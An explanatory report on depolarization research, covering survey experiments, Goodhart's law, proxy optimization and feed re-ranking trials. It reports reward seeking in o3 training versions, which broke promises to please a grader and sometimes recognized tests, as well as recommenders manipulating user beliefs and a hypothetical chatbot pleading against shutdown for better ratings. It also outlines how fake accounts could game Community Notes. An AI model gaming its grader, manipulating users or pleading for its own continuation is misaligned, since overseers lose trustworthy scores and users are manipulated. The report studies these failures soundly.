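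Changes in generosity may sometimes last. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can a Game Help Heal Division?* (2026) describes Tango, an online quiz in which people team up with an anonymous live partner from the other party. One session made players feel warmer toward opponents and divide money more equally, and the effects lasted up to four months. Players experience an opponent's cooperation directly, which might correct the pessimism that limited trust in Fetchenhauer and colleagues' games.

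### Less hostility, but mostly the same views on democracy

Many people worry about partisan hostility because they think it makes citizens tolerate attacks on democracy. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* describes this claim as hotly debated. Some scholars predict dire consequences, while others doubt that hostility weakens support for democratic norms at all.

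Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, tested the idea with five survey experiments. Four of them used a trust game as the treatment instead of the outcome. The researchers led participants, who were always the second player, to believe that an opponent, influenced mainly by their party, had sent them either a large share of the money or nothing in each of three rounds. People who had met generous opponents felt much warmer toward the other party than those who had met distrustful ones. In an abstract, Broockman and colleagues equate the change in hostility across their experiments (12,341 participants in total) to reversing three decades of rising polarization.

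In two of the surveys, participants then saw how their own representative in Congress had voted on three issues. The friendlier participants were no more willing to punish a representative who voted against their wishes, though they should have been if dislike of the other party makes voters excuse their own politicians. They were also no more likely to reward bipartisan votes, and no less likely to adopt their representative's positions. Their support for democratic norms did not change, and neither did their estimates of unemployment and COVID-19 deaths. They improved only on general questions about mixing with opponents, such as how comfortable they would feel around them.

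Broockman and colleagues explain this by how much other information people have. A voter judging a real politician can consider the economy, the politician's record and their own views. Someone asked about an imaginary neighbor from the other party has little to consider except the party. Feelings about the party can therefore affect answers about the neighbor while barely affecting votes.

These experiments measured only immediate effects, so years of hostility could still slowly weaken support for democracy. But Voelkel and colleagues also found that the three treatments from 2022 had no effect on support for undemocratic candidates, for redrawing electoral districts to weaken the other party's votes, or for violence.

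The megastudy makes the answer less simple because some of its treatments targeted views about democracy directly. The table shows some of the effects on 100-point scales. "Fell" means a significant reduction in hostility, but a smaller one than the four most effective treatments produced.

| Treatment | Hostility | Support for undemocratic practices | Support for partisan violence |
|---|---|---|---|
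| Article about an "exhausted majority" in both parties | −10.2 | Rose | No significant change |
| Correction of beliefs about opponents' support for undemocratic acts | Fell | −5.8 | −1.6 |
| Video of people learning that the parties are less divided than they thought | Fell | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Ad in which rival candidates for governor promise to accept the result | Fell | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Video about countries where democracy collapsed | Fell | −4.7 | +2.3 |
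| Article saying that the reader's own party dominates politics | No significant change | Rose | No significant change |

Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced hostility, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for violence. Every treatment that reduced either kind of support also reduced hostility. But a developer who had only the hostility score would have picked the wrong treatments. The article about an exhausted majority ranked second at reducing hostility but increased support for undemocratic practices. Writing about a likeable opponent reduced hostility less, but increased support for undemocratic practices more than any other treatment did.

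Voelkel and colleagues also asked academics and practitioners who work on polarization to forecast the results. Both groups expected a treatment's effect on hostility to correlate at about 0.5 with its effects on the two democratic attitudes. The actual correlations were 0.25 for undemocratic practices and −0.02 for violence.

The one important exception was that treatments that reduced hostility more also tended to make people less willing to vote for candidates of their own party who had violated democratic principles (a correlation of 0.56). Voelkel and colleagues suggest that feelings toward opponents matter more in this case because abandoning your own candidate helps the other side win. However, only the four treatments that reduced hostility most, each by more than 9 points, achieved a significant reduction in this willingness this way. The correction about undemocratic acts and the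 video about collapsing democracies worked best, and better than their effects on hostility would predict. The article about an exhausted majority, one of the four, made people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates but more supportive of undemocratic practices.

All of these political outcomes are statements of opinion or intention. Nobody observed how participants voted, and people who say in a survey that they would abandon a candidate may still vote for them.

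### The nine-country experiment

American results may not apply elsewhere. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment by Eelco Harteveld, Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues in the United States, Brazil and seven European countries. About 18,000 people took part in spring 2022. One-third read that supporters of their favorite party and their least-liked party have a lot in common, then listed at least three similarities. Another third did the same with differences, and the control group did neither.

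On average, writing about similarities made people almost 4 points warmer toward supporters of their least-liked party. The gain was about 10 points in the United Kingdom, 7 in Poland, and 3 to 5 in Germany, Sweden and Italy. In the United States it was about 3 points, which was not clearly distinguishable from zero. There was no real change in France, Spain or Brazil.

Across all nine countries, people who wrote about similarities were less inclined to avoid opponents, especially as friends, and less likely to approve of discriminating against them. They also supported universal suffrage and the other party's right to contest elections more strongly. Their approval of aggression, satisfaction with democracy and intention to vote did not change. Support for compromise seemed to rise, but the increase was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

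The results differed a lot between countries. In the United Kingdom, Poland, Germany and Sweden, at least one attitude toward opponents and at least one political attitude improved. The United States showed hardly any improvement in either kind of attitude, even in avoidance of opponents. In Italy, people became warmer toward opponents but more supportive of aggression, less supportive of compromise, and less democratic.

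Berntzen told the University of Bergen that the results show "a clear causal relationship" between polarization and political intolerance. The Italian results alone make that hard to accept as a general claim. The experiment also measured only survey answers, not how participants treated anyone, so those who approved less of discrimination may not discriminate less.

### Why the American results look different

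Berntzen's explanation is that polarization in the United States may have become too high for an experiment to reduce. This doesn't fit the megastudy, in which 23 treatments reduced hostility among Americans.

In the megastudy, correcting Americans' beliefs about their opponents cut support for undemocratic practices by 5.8 points within a single survey. This is evidence against the idea that Americans have argued about democracy for so long that their views on it are fixed. Those views can change, at least briefly, but making people like the other party more is not an effective way to change them.

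Political institutions are another possible explanation. Where one party can win nearly all the power, people have more to fear from losing and may be less generous about their opponents' rights, even if they feel warmer toward them. This might explain the United States, but the United Kingdom also concentrates power in the winning party, and it had some of the broadest improvements of the nine countries. The presence of a radical right party may matter more. In Germany and Sweden, where other parties have tried to keep the radical right out of power, some voters may think that denying it certain rights protects democracy, and feeling warmer toward its supporters would not necessarily change that view.

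The American result may also be mostly due to the small sample. The experiment had about 2,000 people per country, split into three groups, so each group had fewer than 700. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 1,090 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point change in warmth, and any effect of that change is likely to be smaller still. The American part of the experiment is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the case that warmth has few political effects in the United States rests mainly on the much larger American studies.

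It is also unclear whether warmth caused the positive results. In France, people became less inclined to avoid opponents although they felt no warmer toward them, and in Brazil support for undemocratic norms fell slightly without any clear change in warmth. Listing things you have in common with someone could directly affect your answer about whether they should be allowed to vote. In a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed more of the effects to feelings about ordinary supporters than to feelings about politicians, but such an analysis can't rule out a direct influence of the writing task. They had also planned to compare people who wrote about similarities with people who wrote about differences, but they used the control group as the comparison instead because writing about differences did not increase hostility and in some countries seemed to reduce it. Perhaps thinking about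 opponents in any detail makes people a little kinder.

The nine-country experiment is therefore good evidence that a short exercise can improve what people in some countries say about opponents' rights, but weaker evidence that warmer feelings caused the improvement. If it came from thinking about what the two sides share, a chatbot or feed trained to raise warmth might not produce the same improvement, because it could raise warmth by other methods, such as flattery or amusing videos.

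Experiments that follow people into ordinary life would be much more informative. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a treatment just a few days before Thanksgiving, since most reductions in hostility fade within two weeks, and, with their consent, use their phones to see how long they stay with relatives from the other party. It would be cheaper to offer participants a conversation with a real opponent and record who accepts, as researchers have done after chatbot conversations (a later section covers the results).

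## Why can a valid measure fail once a system optimizes for it?

A valid measure can still make a poor optimization target, because researchers check validity when nobody is trying to raise the score.

### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization breaks the link between a proxy and the goal it stands for.

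In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score also selects for noise. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so the highest scores tend to include errors that raised them. Suppose a platform tests 100 feed designs and launches the one whose users rated opponents most warmly. That design is probably better than average, but its test group probably also happened to be unusually good-natured. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

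Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. In a normal feed, fewer insults probably go with more constructive arguments. But a system that pushes insults to zero may do so by removing political argument altogether. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this failure as harder to anticipate than selection for noise, because the change in behavior is sharp.

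In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. For example, people who trust others may rate their opponents warmly and also treat them fairly, because their trust causes both. If a chatbot makes users embarrassed to give low ratings, the ratings rise, but the users' trust doesn't change, and so neither does how they treat opponents.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people manipulate the measure to serve their own aims. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. If a platform promoted influencers for reconciling with their opponents, influencers might similarly stage feuds so that they could make up on camera.

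These failures often occur together. Noise and extreme values cause problems even when a system only selects among existing options, so a measure can badly mislead a platform without any manipulation.

### How much of a winning score is real?

Suppose a system tests 100 candidate treatments. Each has a true effect and an inflation effect, but the system measures only their sum and picks the treatment with the highest total. The two effects are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 1.

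The standard deviation of the total is √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the inflation. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which gives the winner's expected score. A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then gives the part that is real:

real part = score × (variance of true effects) / (variance of true effects + variance of inflation)

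| Standard deviation of inflation | Winner's score | Real part | Chance that the winner's true effect is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Practically none |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | About 1 percent |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | About 20 percent |

When inflation varies as much as the true effects, half of the winning score is real. When its standard deviation is three times that of the true effects, the winning score more than doubles, but only a tenth of it is real and one winner in five makes polarization worse. A developer choosing between two such measures by which one showed more improvement would therefore choose the worse one.

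Testing more treatments helps a little. With 10,000 candidates and the larger inflation, the top-scoring treatment scores about 12.2, of which 1.2 is real, compared with 0.8 when there were 100 candidates. But the gap between the score and the true value also grows, from 7.1 to 11.0.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart failure to overcome, because a developer can use Bayes' rule to discount each score for the expected inflation. The discount makes the forecast more accurate, but it changes which treatment ranks first only when some kinds of treatment are easier to inflate than others. Suppose a flattering chatbot scores 5 and a correction of false beliefs scores 2, but on average only a tenth of the score is real for treatments like the chatbot, compared with half for treatments like the correction. Their expected true effects are 0.5 and 1.0, so the developer should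 choose the correction. But the developer can only learn those fractions by checking some treatments of each kind against a better measure.

### When inflation has a heavy tail

Normally distributed inflation is a fairly mild assumption, since values ten standard deviations above the average practically never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common. Suppose one of the 100 treatments is a chatbot that begs users not to give it a low rating because it would be shut down, and this adds 30 to its score. It will get the highest score whatever its true effect is. On average, its true effect will be zero, the same as for a treatment picked at random.

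Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. Let *V* be the true value and *X* the error, independent of each other. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as the threshold *t* rises,

average of *V* among options with *V* + *X* ≥ *t* → average of *V* among all options

So extreme selection ends up no better than choosing at random. But if the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, harder selection keeps producing better options.

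They also simulated the process by drawing up to 65,536 options and keeping the one with the highest score. Except in one extreme case, the error had half the standard deviation of the true value, so the score and the true value correlated at 0.89, higher than the 0.83 correlation between effects on warmth and giving in the megastudy. With normal error, the selected option's true value kept rising as the number of options grew. With heavier-tailed error, a high correlation did not protect against a few extreme errors. The selected option's true value rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried, and in five of them the decline began at around 100 to 1,000 options.

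*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which too much optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies.

A feeling thermometer stops at 100, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the worst case, but the bound still leaves room for large false gains. The treatments that Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood reviewed reduced animosity by 5.4 points on average, so a trick that got people to add 40 points to their answers would beat every genuine treatment without coming near the end of the scale.

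Assuming that error is independent of true value may also be too optimistic. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre options have any error. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options, and selection again achieves nothing in the limit. Depolarization could easily work like this if flattery changes few attitudes but sometimes raises ratings a lot.

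### Why a correlation across people is not enough

Gidron and colleagues found that Israelis who rated a party coldly also discriminated more in money games. This supports using the thermometer to describe voters, but the thermometer is a suitable target only if a system that raises someone's rating also improves that person's conduct.

Medical researchers have a similar problem, because they often can't wait years to learn whether a drug prevents deaths. They use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for the true one. Ross Prentice, a biostatistician, proposed a strict test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate must "capture" the whole relationship between the treatment and the true endpoint. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurements, learning which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the true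 endpoint:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

For the thermometer, this means comparing people who rate the out-party at 40 after talking to a chatbot with people who give the same rating without talking to one. If the thermometer is a good surrogate for fair treatment, both groups should treat opponents equally well.

The test fails when a treatment also affects the outcome directly. Suppose that among ordinary citizens, each extra degree of warmth goes with a rise of half a percentage point in the share who trust an opponent with money, and that this link is causal. A chatbot makes its users 10 degrees warmer by portraying opponents as lovable fools. The warmth should raise trust by 5 points, but few people hand money to a fool, so the portrayal lowers it directly by 8:

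total effect on trust = (10 × 0.5) − 8 = −3 percentage points

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate measure that is associated with the true outcome but still makes that outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac deaths. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

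Polarization research may already contain similar cases. The megastudy's "exhausted majority" article reduced hostility but increased support for undemocratic practices, and the nine-country experiment made Italians warmer toward opponents but more supportive of aggression. These are true surrogate paradoxes only if hostile people are normally less democratic, in the first case, or more aggressive, in the second. Researchers dispute whether hostile people are less democratic. The British results were much better than the Italian ones, so a surrogate that works in one country could fail in another.

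Passing Prentice's test does not prove that a surrogate is reliable either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* reports the criticism that the test ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. In the thermometer example, people who reached 40 because of the chatbot must have started below 40. They may differ from the comparison group in temperament or news habits, and those differences could hide a harm or suggest one that does not exist.

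A more useful check is to compare treatments instead of people and see whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains when this works. If a cancer drug's direct harm is unrelated to its effect on the surrogate, a larger improvement in the surrogate can still predict a larger improvement in survival. But if the harm grows in proportion to the benefit, improving the surrogate may not help patients at all.

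The megastudy's correlation of 0.83 is evidence of this better kind, but it has two weaknesses. Each treatment's effects on warmth and giving were measured in the same participants, so a treatment group that happened to include many friendly people would score high on both, which could raise the correlation. The correlation also applies only to treatments like the 25 in that study, and a system searching by trial and error may find one that works in a completely different way.

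### What happens when AI systems optimize a proxy

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a language model optimizes too hard against these predictions. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against these smaller reward models.

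At first, both scores rose. Then the large model's score, which represented the true goal, began to fall while the smaller model's score kept going up. When the system generated *n* answers and kept the one with the best predicted score, the true score followed this curve:

true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behavior, *α* is the initial rate of improvement, and *β* is how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that rate. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at *d* = *α*/*β*, so going twice as far as the best point erases the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

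Noise like that in the worked example can't explain this, because in that example the winner's true effect always rises with its score. Something else must also have gone wrong. Larger reward models and more training data both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. That should worry a platform hoping to predict changes in hostility from a small survey, especially because one person's thermometer rating is noisy.

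A common safeguard is to penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behavior. In these experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve results at a given distance from that behavior. Kwa and colleagues later showed that the safeguard can fail badly. They trained a small language model with a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the", and kept adjusting the penalty to hold the model near its original behavior. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that overused "the". Later, the word filled much of its output, and its score had passed a billion.

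The penalty fails because it depends mostly on how often a model behaves strangely and hardly at all on how high each strange output scores. An output that scores 10,000 points raises the average by 10 even if the model produces it only once in 1,000 answers. However, Kwa and colleagues built in the heavy tail themselves, and the two existing reward models they examined appeared to have light tails. They suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues found came from errors linked to low quality.

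More recent models may also learn what their grader, the process that scores them, rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, while its developers value honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did a coding task in which finishing meant breaking an explicit promise.

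| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless questions of programming style, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. A different model, trained to cheat on tests, was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences as the unmodified one.

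These experiments were about code and promises, and the versions of o3 were not the ones OpenAI released to the public. But a chatbot trained on thermometer readings also has a grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that when the grader rewards the right thing, a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves exactly like one pursuing its developers' aims, so good scores can't distinguish the two. They also found that models sometimes recognize such a test and choose the answer they expect the testers to want. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the system being optimized could itself become the adversary. A held-out survey would be a weaker check if the chatbot could anticipate it.

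### Recommenders that reduce polarization in simulations

In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) built a recommender whose rewards were meant to depolarize its users. Each simulated user had a political belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right). Content close to that belief pulled the belief toward it, and content more than 1 point away pushed the belief further away. Users were more likely to click on content they agreed with, and they could leave if they saw too much they didn't like. The recommender's only inputs were its recent recommendations and which of them got clicks.

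The system earned a point for each click on content that leaned left, leaned right or was centrist, and nothing for clicks on anything more extreme. Sparr never rewarded it for changing beliefs, but changing them was a good way to earn more points. It learned to infer users' political positions, show far-right users ordinary right-wing content until they had moderated a little, and then offer them content that only leaned right. It did the same for far-left users with left-wing content. By the end, most of the 1,000 test users had beliefs near −0.25 or 0.25, with a smaller group around zero.

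Users clicked on 51 percent of the depolarizing recommender's suggestions, compared with 60 percent for a recommender rewarded for each click, and 23 percent of users left the platform, compared with 15 percent. The depolarizing recommender worked least well on users at the extremes, who could leave before it had moved them far enough. In a survey of only the remaining users, each of these departures would look like depolarization.

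Sparr wrote the rules for how beliefs change, so the simulation shows that a recommender could learn this strategy if people responded that way, but it doesn't show that they do. The simulation also models opinions, while most proposals for depolarization aim to reduce hostility. In both cases, the general problem would be that a reward for moderate clicks can turn into a reward for making people moderate.

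*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) puts opinions directly into the target. Its recommender estimates users' opinions from clicks and balances engagement against polarization. In simulations with 15 users, it reduced polarization considerably while keeping engagement high. The simulations counted an opinion as polarized if it was below −0.5 or above 0.5, and added up the squared distances beyond those limits. This measure penalizes extreme opinions even when everyone agrees, and misses a division between two moderate camps. If all 15 users agreed at 0.9, the score would be 15 × 0.4² = 2.4, but if they split into two camps at −0.5 and 0.5, it would be zero. Optimizing for this measure also means deciding which opinions people ought to hold, which Stray and colleagues wanted to avoid.

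Another method lowers a polarization score without changing any user's opinion. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella, 2019) studies recommenders that predict how each user would rate each item, and defines polarization as how much the predicted ratings vary across users. The researchers added artificial users and had an algorithm choose their ratings to bring the predictions closer together. They call these ratings "antidote data" because the technique comes from research on poisoning a system with false data. Adding about 1 percent more users typically improved the polarization or fairness of the recommendations by around 50 percent.

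This is a legitimate way to change recommendations, and the overall accuracy of the predictions remained good. But the score measures the recommender's predictions, not its users. If one viewer would give a documentary one star and another would give it five, a system that predicts two and four gets a better polarization score than one that predicts both ratings correctly. Adding antidote data also doesn't require access to the algorithm, so anyone who can create enough fake accounts could improve or ruin a platform's score.

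One response to recommenders like Sparr's is to penalize them for changing what users want. In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed that developers estimate how a recommender would shift users' preferences before launching it, and train it to stay within a range of shifts the developers consider safe. In their simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulating users and still generated engagement.

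Depolarization makes this harder because its goal is to change attitudes, so a penalty on every change would also penalize success. A developer could reward a fall in hostility while penalizing changes in policy opinions, measured against a control group because opinions also move with the news. That penalty would have caught Sparr's recommender, provided the developer checked left-wing and right-wing users separately. In a single average, the left moving right and the right moving left would largely cancel out. The penalty would not catch a chatbot that talked people into giving higher ratings without changing their policy opinions.

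## What happened when social media feeds were re-ranked to reduce polarization?

Re-ranking feeds made Americans slightly less hostile to the other party in two large experiments. In one, participants rated the out-party about two degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer. In the other, the gap between in-party and out-party ratings narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Experiments that changed feeds in cruder ways, such as showing the newest posts first, found no effect on hostility.

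The experimental algorithms mostly scored posts, for instance for how insulting or compassionate they looked, and reordered the feed by those scores. None of them optimized feeling-thermometer ratings, because a feed algorithm has to score every post within a second or so, and nobody can survey a user after each one. The researchers used surveys afterwards to check whether people's attitudes had changed. Better post scores could therefore come with a large change in attitudes, a small one or none.

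### How a post gets its score

One method is to use a classifier, a model trained on comments that people have labeled. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, first built its Perspective API to detect toxic comments and later added traits it considers bridging. Stray and colleagues used it for two of their five algorithms. The first ranked posts by the average of six traits: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The second also subtracted points for bad traits:

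score = *B* − ½*D* − ½*T*

Here *B* is the average of the six bridging traits, *D* covers divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and moral outrage, and *T* covers toxicity, including insults and threats. Suppose a story about a lost dog scores 0.6 on *B* and zero on the others, while a careful but angry post about police violence scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The dog story's combined score is 0.6 and the police post's is 0.3. The formula doesn't include whether a post is about politics, so ranking by it can raise a feed's average score by moving political argument down.

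Classifiers can also learn to detect something other than the intended trait. Stray and colleagues had planned to include a seventh bridging trait, nuance, but dropped it because the classifier mostly measured comment length, which they blame on poor training data. The standard accuracy test did not reveal the problem. The classifier ranked a nuanced comment above one without nuance 88 percent of the time, slightly better than the classifiers they kept for reasoning, curiosity and affinity. Long comments probably tend to be more nuanced, so a model that measures length can pass such a test. If a platform had used this classifier to rank posts, people could have gained reach by padding theirs. The researchers also dropped the classifiers for profanity and flirtation because they flagged too many constructive posts.

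A second method is to classify posts with a language model. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer eight yes-or-no questions about every political post. The questions matched the eight outcomes measured in the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, including partisan animosity, support for violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if at least four answers were yes. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds met this threshold, which was roughly a tenth of all the posts they saw.

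Some of the definitions were broad. The one for biased evaluation of facts covered posts that "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes most political writing. A post needed three more of the eight traits to count as hostile, but several of the traits tended to occur together. The rule flagged 34 percent of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29 percent of those in Democrats'.

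### Scoring approval from both sides

The third method, an algorithm called Diverse Approval, looks for posts that people on both sides would value. Stray and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, and its bridging score was the lower of the two. A post that scores 5 and 3 therefore ranks below one that scores 4 and 4. The ratings are the model's guesses about hypothetical people, and the researchers did not systematically check them against real partisans.

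Community Notes, the system on X that attaches corrections to misleading posts, applies the same idea to real ratings. Contributors write notes and rate one another's as helpful or not. In simplified form, the algorithm assumes that

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

Contributors don't report their politics. The algorithm estimates all these quantities from their ratings, placing people who tend to approve of the same notes near each other. The last term accounts for approval that a note gets only because it suits one side. X shows the note if the remaining helpfulness is high enough.

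Suppose 900 raters lean left (position +1) and 100 lean right (position −1), and all are equally generous. For simplicity, set the average to zero. Note A pleases 90 percent of the left-leaning raters and 10 percent of the right-leaning raters, while Note B pleases 70 percent of each group.

| | Share of all raters who approve | Helpfulness | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 82% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
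| Note B | 70% | 0.7 | 0 |

A would win a simple vote, but Community Notes ranks B higher. Another thousand left-leaning raters would not help A, because the algorithm would attribute their approval to A's slant.

A more patient group could get around this. If 50 accounts first rated ordinary notes the way right-leaning contributors do, the algorithm would place them on the right. If they all then approved of Note A, its support on the right would rise from 10 to 40 percent and its helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.65. The same accounts could also block a good note by rejecting it. It is hard to know how often this happens, because faked ratings look the same as sincere ones. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in February 2025 that governments and news organizations were increasingly gaming the system, but his post gave no evidence.

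Even an honest rating doesn't measure hostility, because two people can agree that a note about a doctored photograph is helpful while disliking each other as much as before.

### Ten days on X

Piccardi and colleagues tested their hostility score on 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feed on X. After three days without changes, 727 joined an experiment that tested showing less hostile content, and 529 joined one that tested showing more. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds stayed as they were. The changes lasted a week, and the main survey followed the next day.

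| | Hostile posts seen, compared with control | Warmth toward the out-party (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Removing nearly all the hostile posts changed users' feelings about as much as adding a few did. The added posts may have had unusually strong effects, since the algorithm drew them from the 100 highest-scoring ones, and the intervals are wide. But the comparison shows that a feed's score is a poor guide to how much its users change. A platform could truthfully report that it had cut hostile content by 91 percent when its users' feelings had warmed by only two degrees.

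The experiment is less vulnerable than most to participants trying to please the researchers. When asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience, 74 percent said they had noticed nothing, and this share was similar in all the groups. By contrast, people who watch a video about friendly opponents can easily guess its purpose.

There is less evidence that the change was deep or lasting. In short surveys inside the feed, the gain was larger, at 3.24 degrees, while the hostile posts were hidden. Some of that may have faded by the next day, although the intervals overlap. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the later survey showed no significant difference in their emotions over the week. None of the seven other attitudes, including support for violence and for undemocratic practices, changed significantly after correction for multiple tests,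 and there was no further follow-up with the participants.

The final survey also didn't ask participants how warmly they felt toward their own party. The data released with the published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), include that measure only from before the experiment. The two-degree gain is therefore in warmth toward the opposing party, and it is unknown whether the gap between warmth toward the two parties narrowed by more or less than that.

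### Six months on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and longer. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five algorithms that changed what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit in a desktop browser. The table shows each algorithm's effects in standard deviations. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Algorithm | What it did | Polarization | User experience |
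|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts with bridging traits up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved divisive and toxic posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ideologically surprising ones | −0.020 | −0.064* |
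| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization. It chose posts by outlet and by how well they matched topics the user already saw, without scoring them for hostility or bridging. Diverse Approval, which aimed most directly at agreement between the parties, had the smallest estimated effect. The differences between the algorithms are too uncertain to rank them, but the results provide little evidence that bridging scores are responsible for reducing hostility.

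The combined result is also fragile. The fall of 0.027 standard deviations in the polarization index is statistically significant, but the 1.5-degree narrowing of the thermometer gap is significant only at the 10 percent level, with a 95 percent interval from a narrowing of 3.0 degrees to a widening of 0.1. The index fell partly because people felt warmer toward the out-party (by 0.025 standard deviations) and partly because they felt cooler toward their own (by 0.028), though neither change is significant separately.

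About half of the improvement may therefore come from people feeling less warmly toward their own party, which a later section considers as a deliberate way to improve the score. Stray and colleagues call their 1.5-degree narrowing of the thermometer gap similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the earlier figure counts only warmth toward opponents. If warmth toward opponents rose as much as warmth toward the in-party fell, the comparable figure for Stray and colleagues is about 0.75 degrees.

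General social trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale (0.062 standard deviations), more than twice the effect on polarization. The printed question runs from 0 (most people can be trusted) to 100 (you can't be too careful), so the researchers presumably reversed the answers, though they don't mention doing so. Empathy with the out-party and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. For violence, the 95 percent interval excludes a reduction larger than about 0.015 standard deviations, so the algorithms almost certainly did not reduce support for violence by as much as they reduced polarization. For empathy, the interval can't rule out a gain twice the size of the effect on polarization.

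People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse. The researchers asked whether users had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, had a negative experience or seen content that was bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes algorithms. Stray and colleagues suggest that this was because news can be depressing and posts from unfamiliar accounts displaced ones people valued. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A platform might therefore not lose much business by adopting such an algorithm, even if its users enjoyed it less.

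About 17,000 people installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for a week, but only 5,700 answered the survey before the November election and 3,739 answered the one in January. The trial's registration, Beknazar-Yuzbashev's *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), had put the upper limit for the last survey at 12,000. The treatment and control groups answered the later surveys at similar rates, so dropout probably did not create the effect, but it makes it less certain that the result applies to people who wouldn't keep a research extension installed for months.

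### Why other feed experiments found nothing

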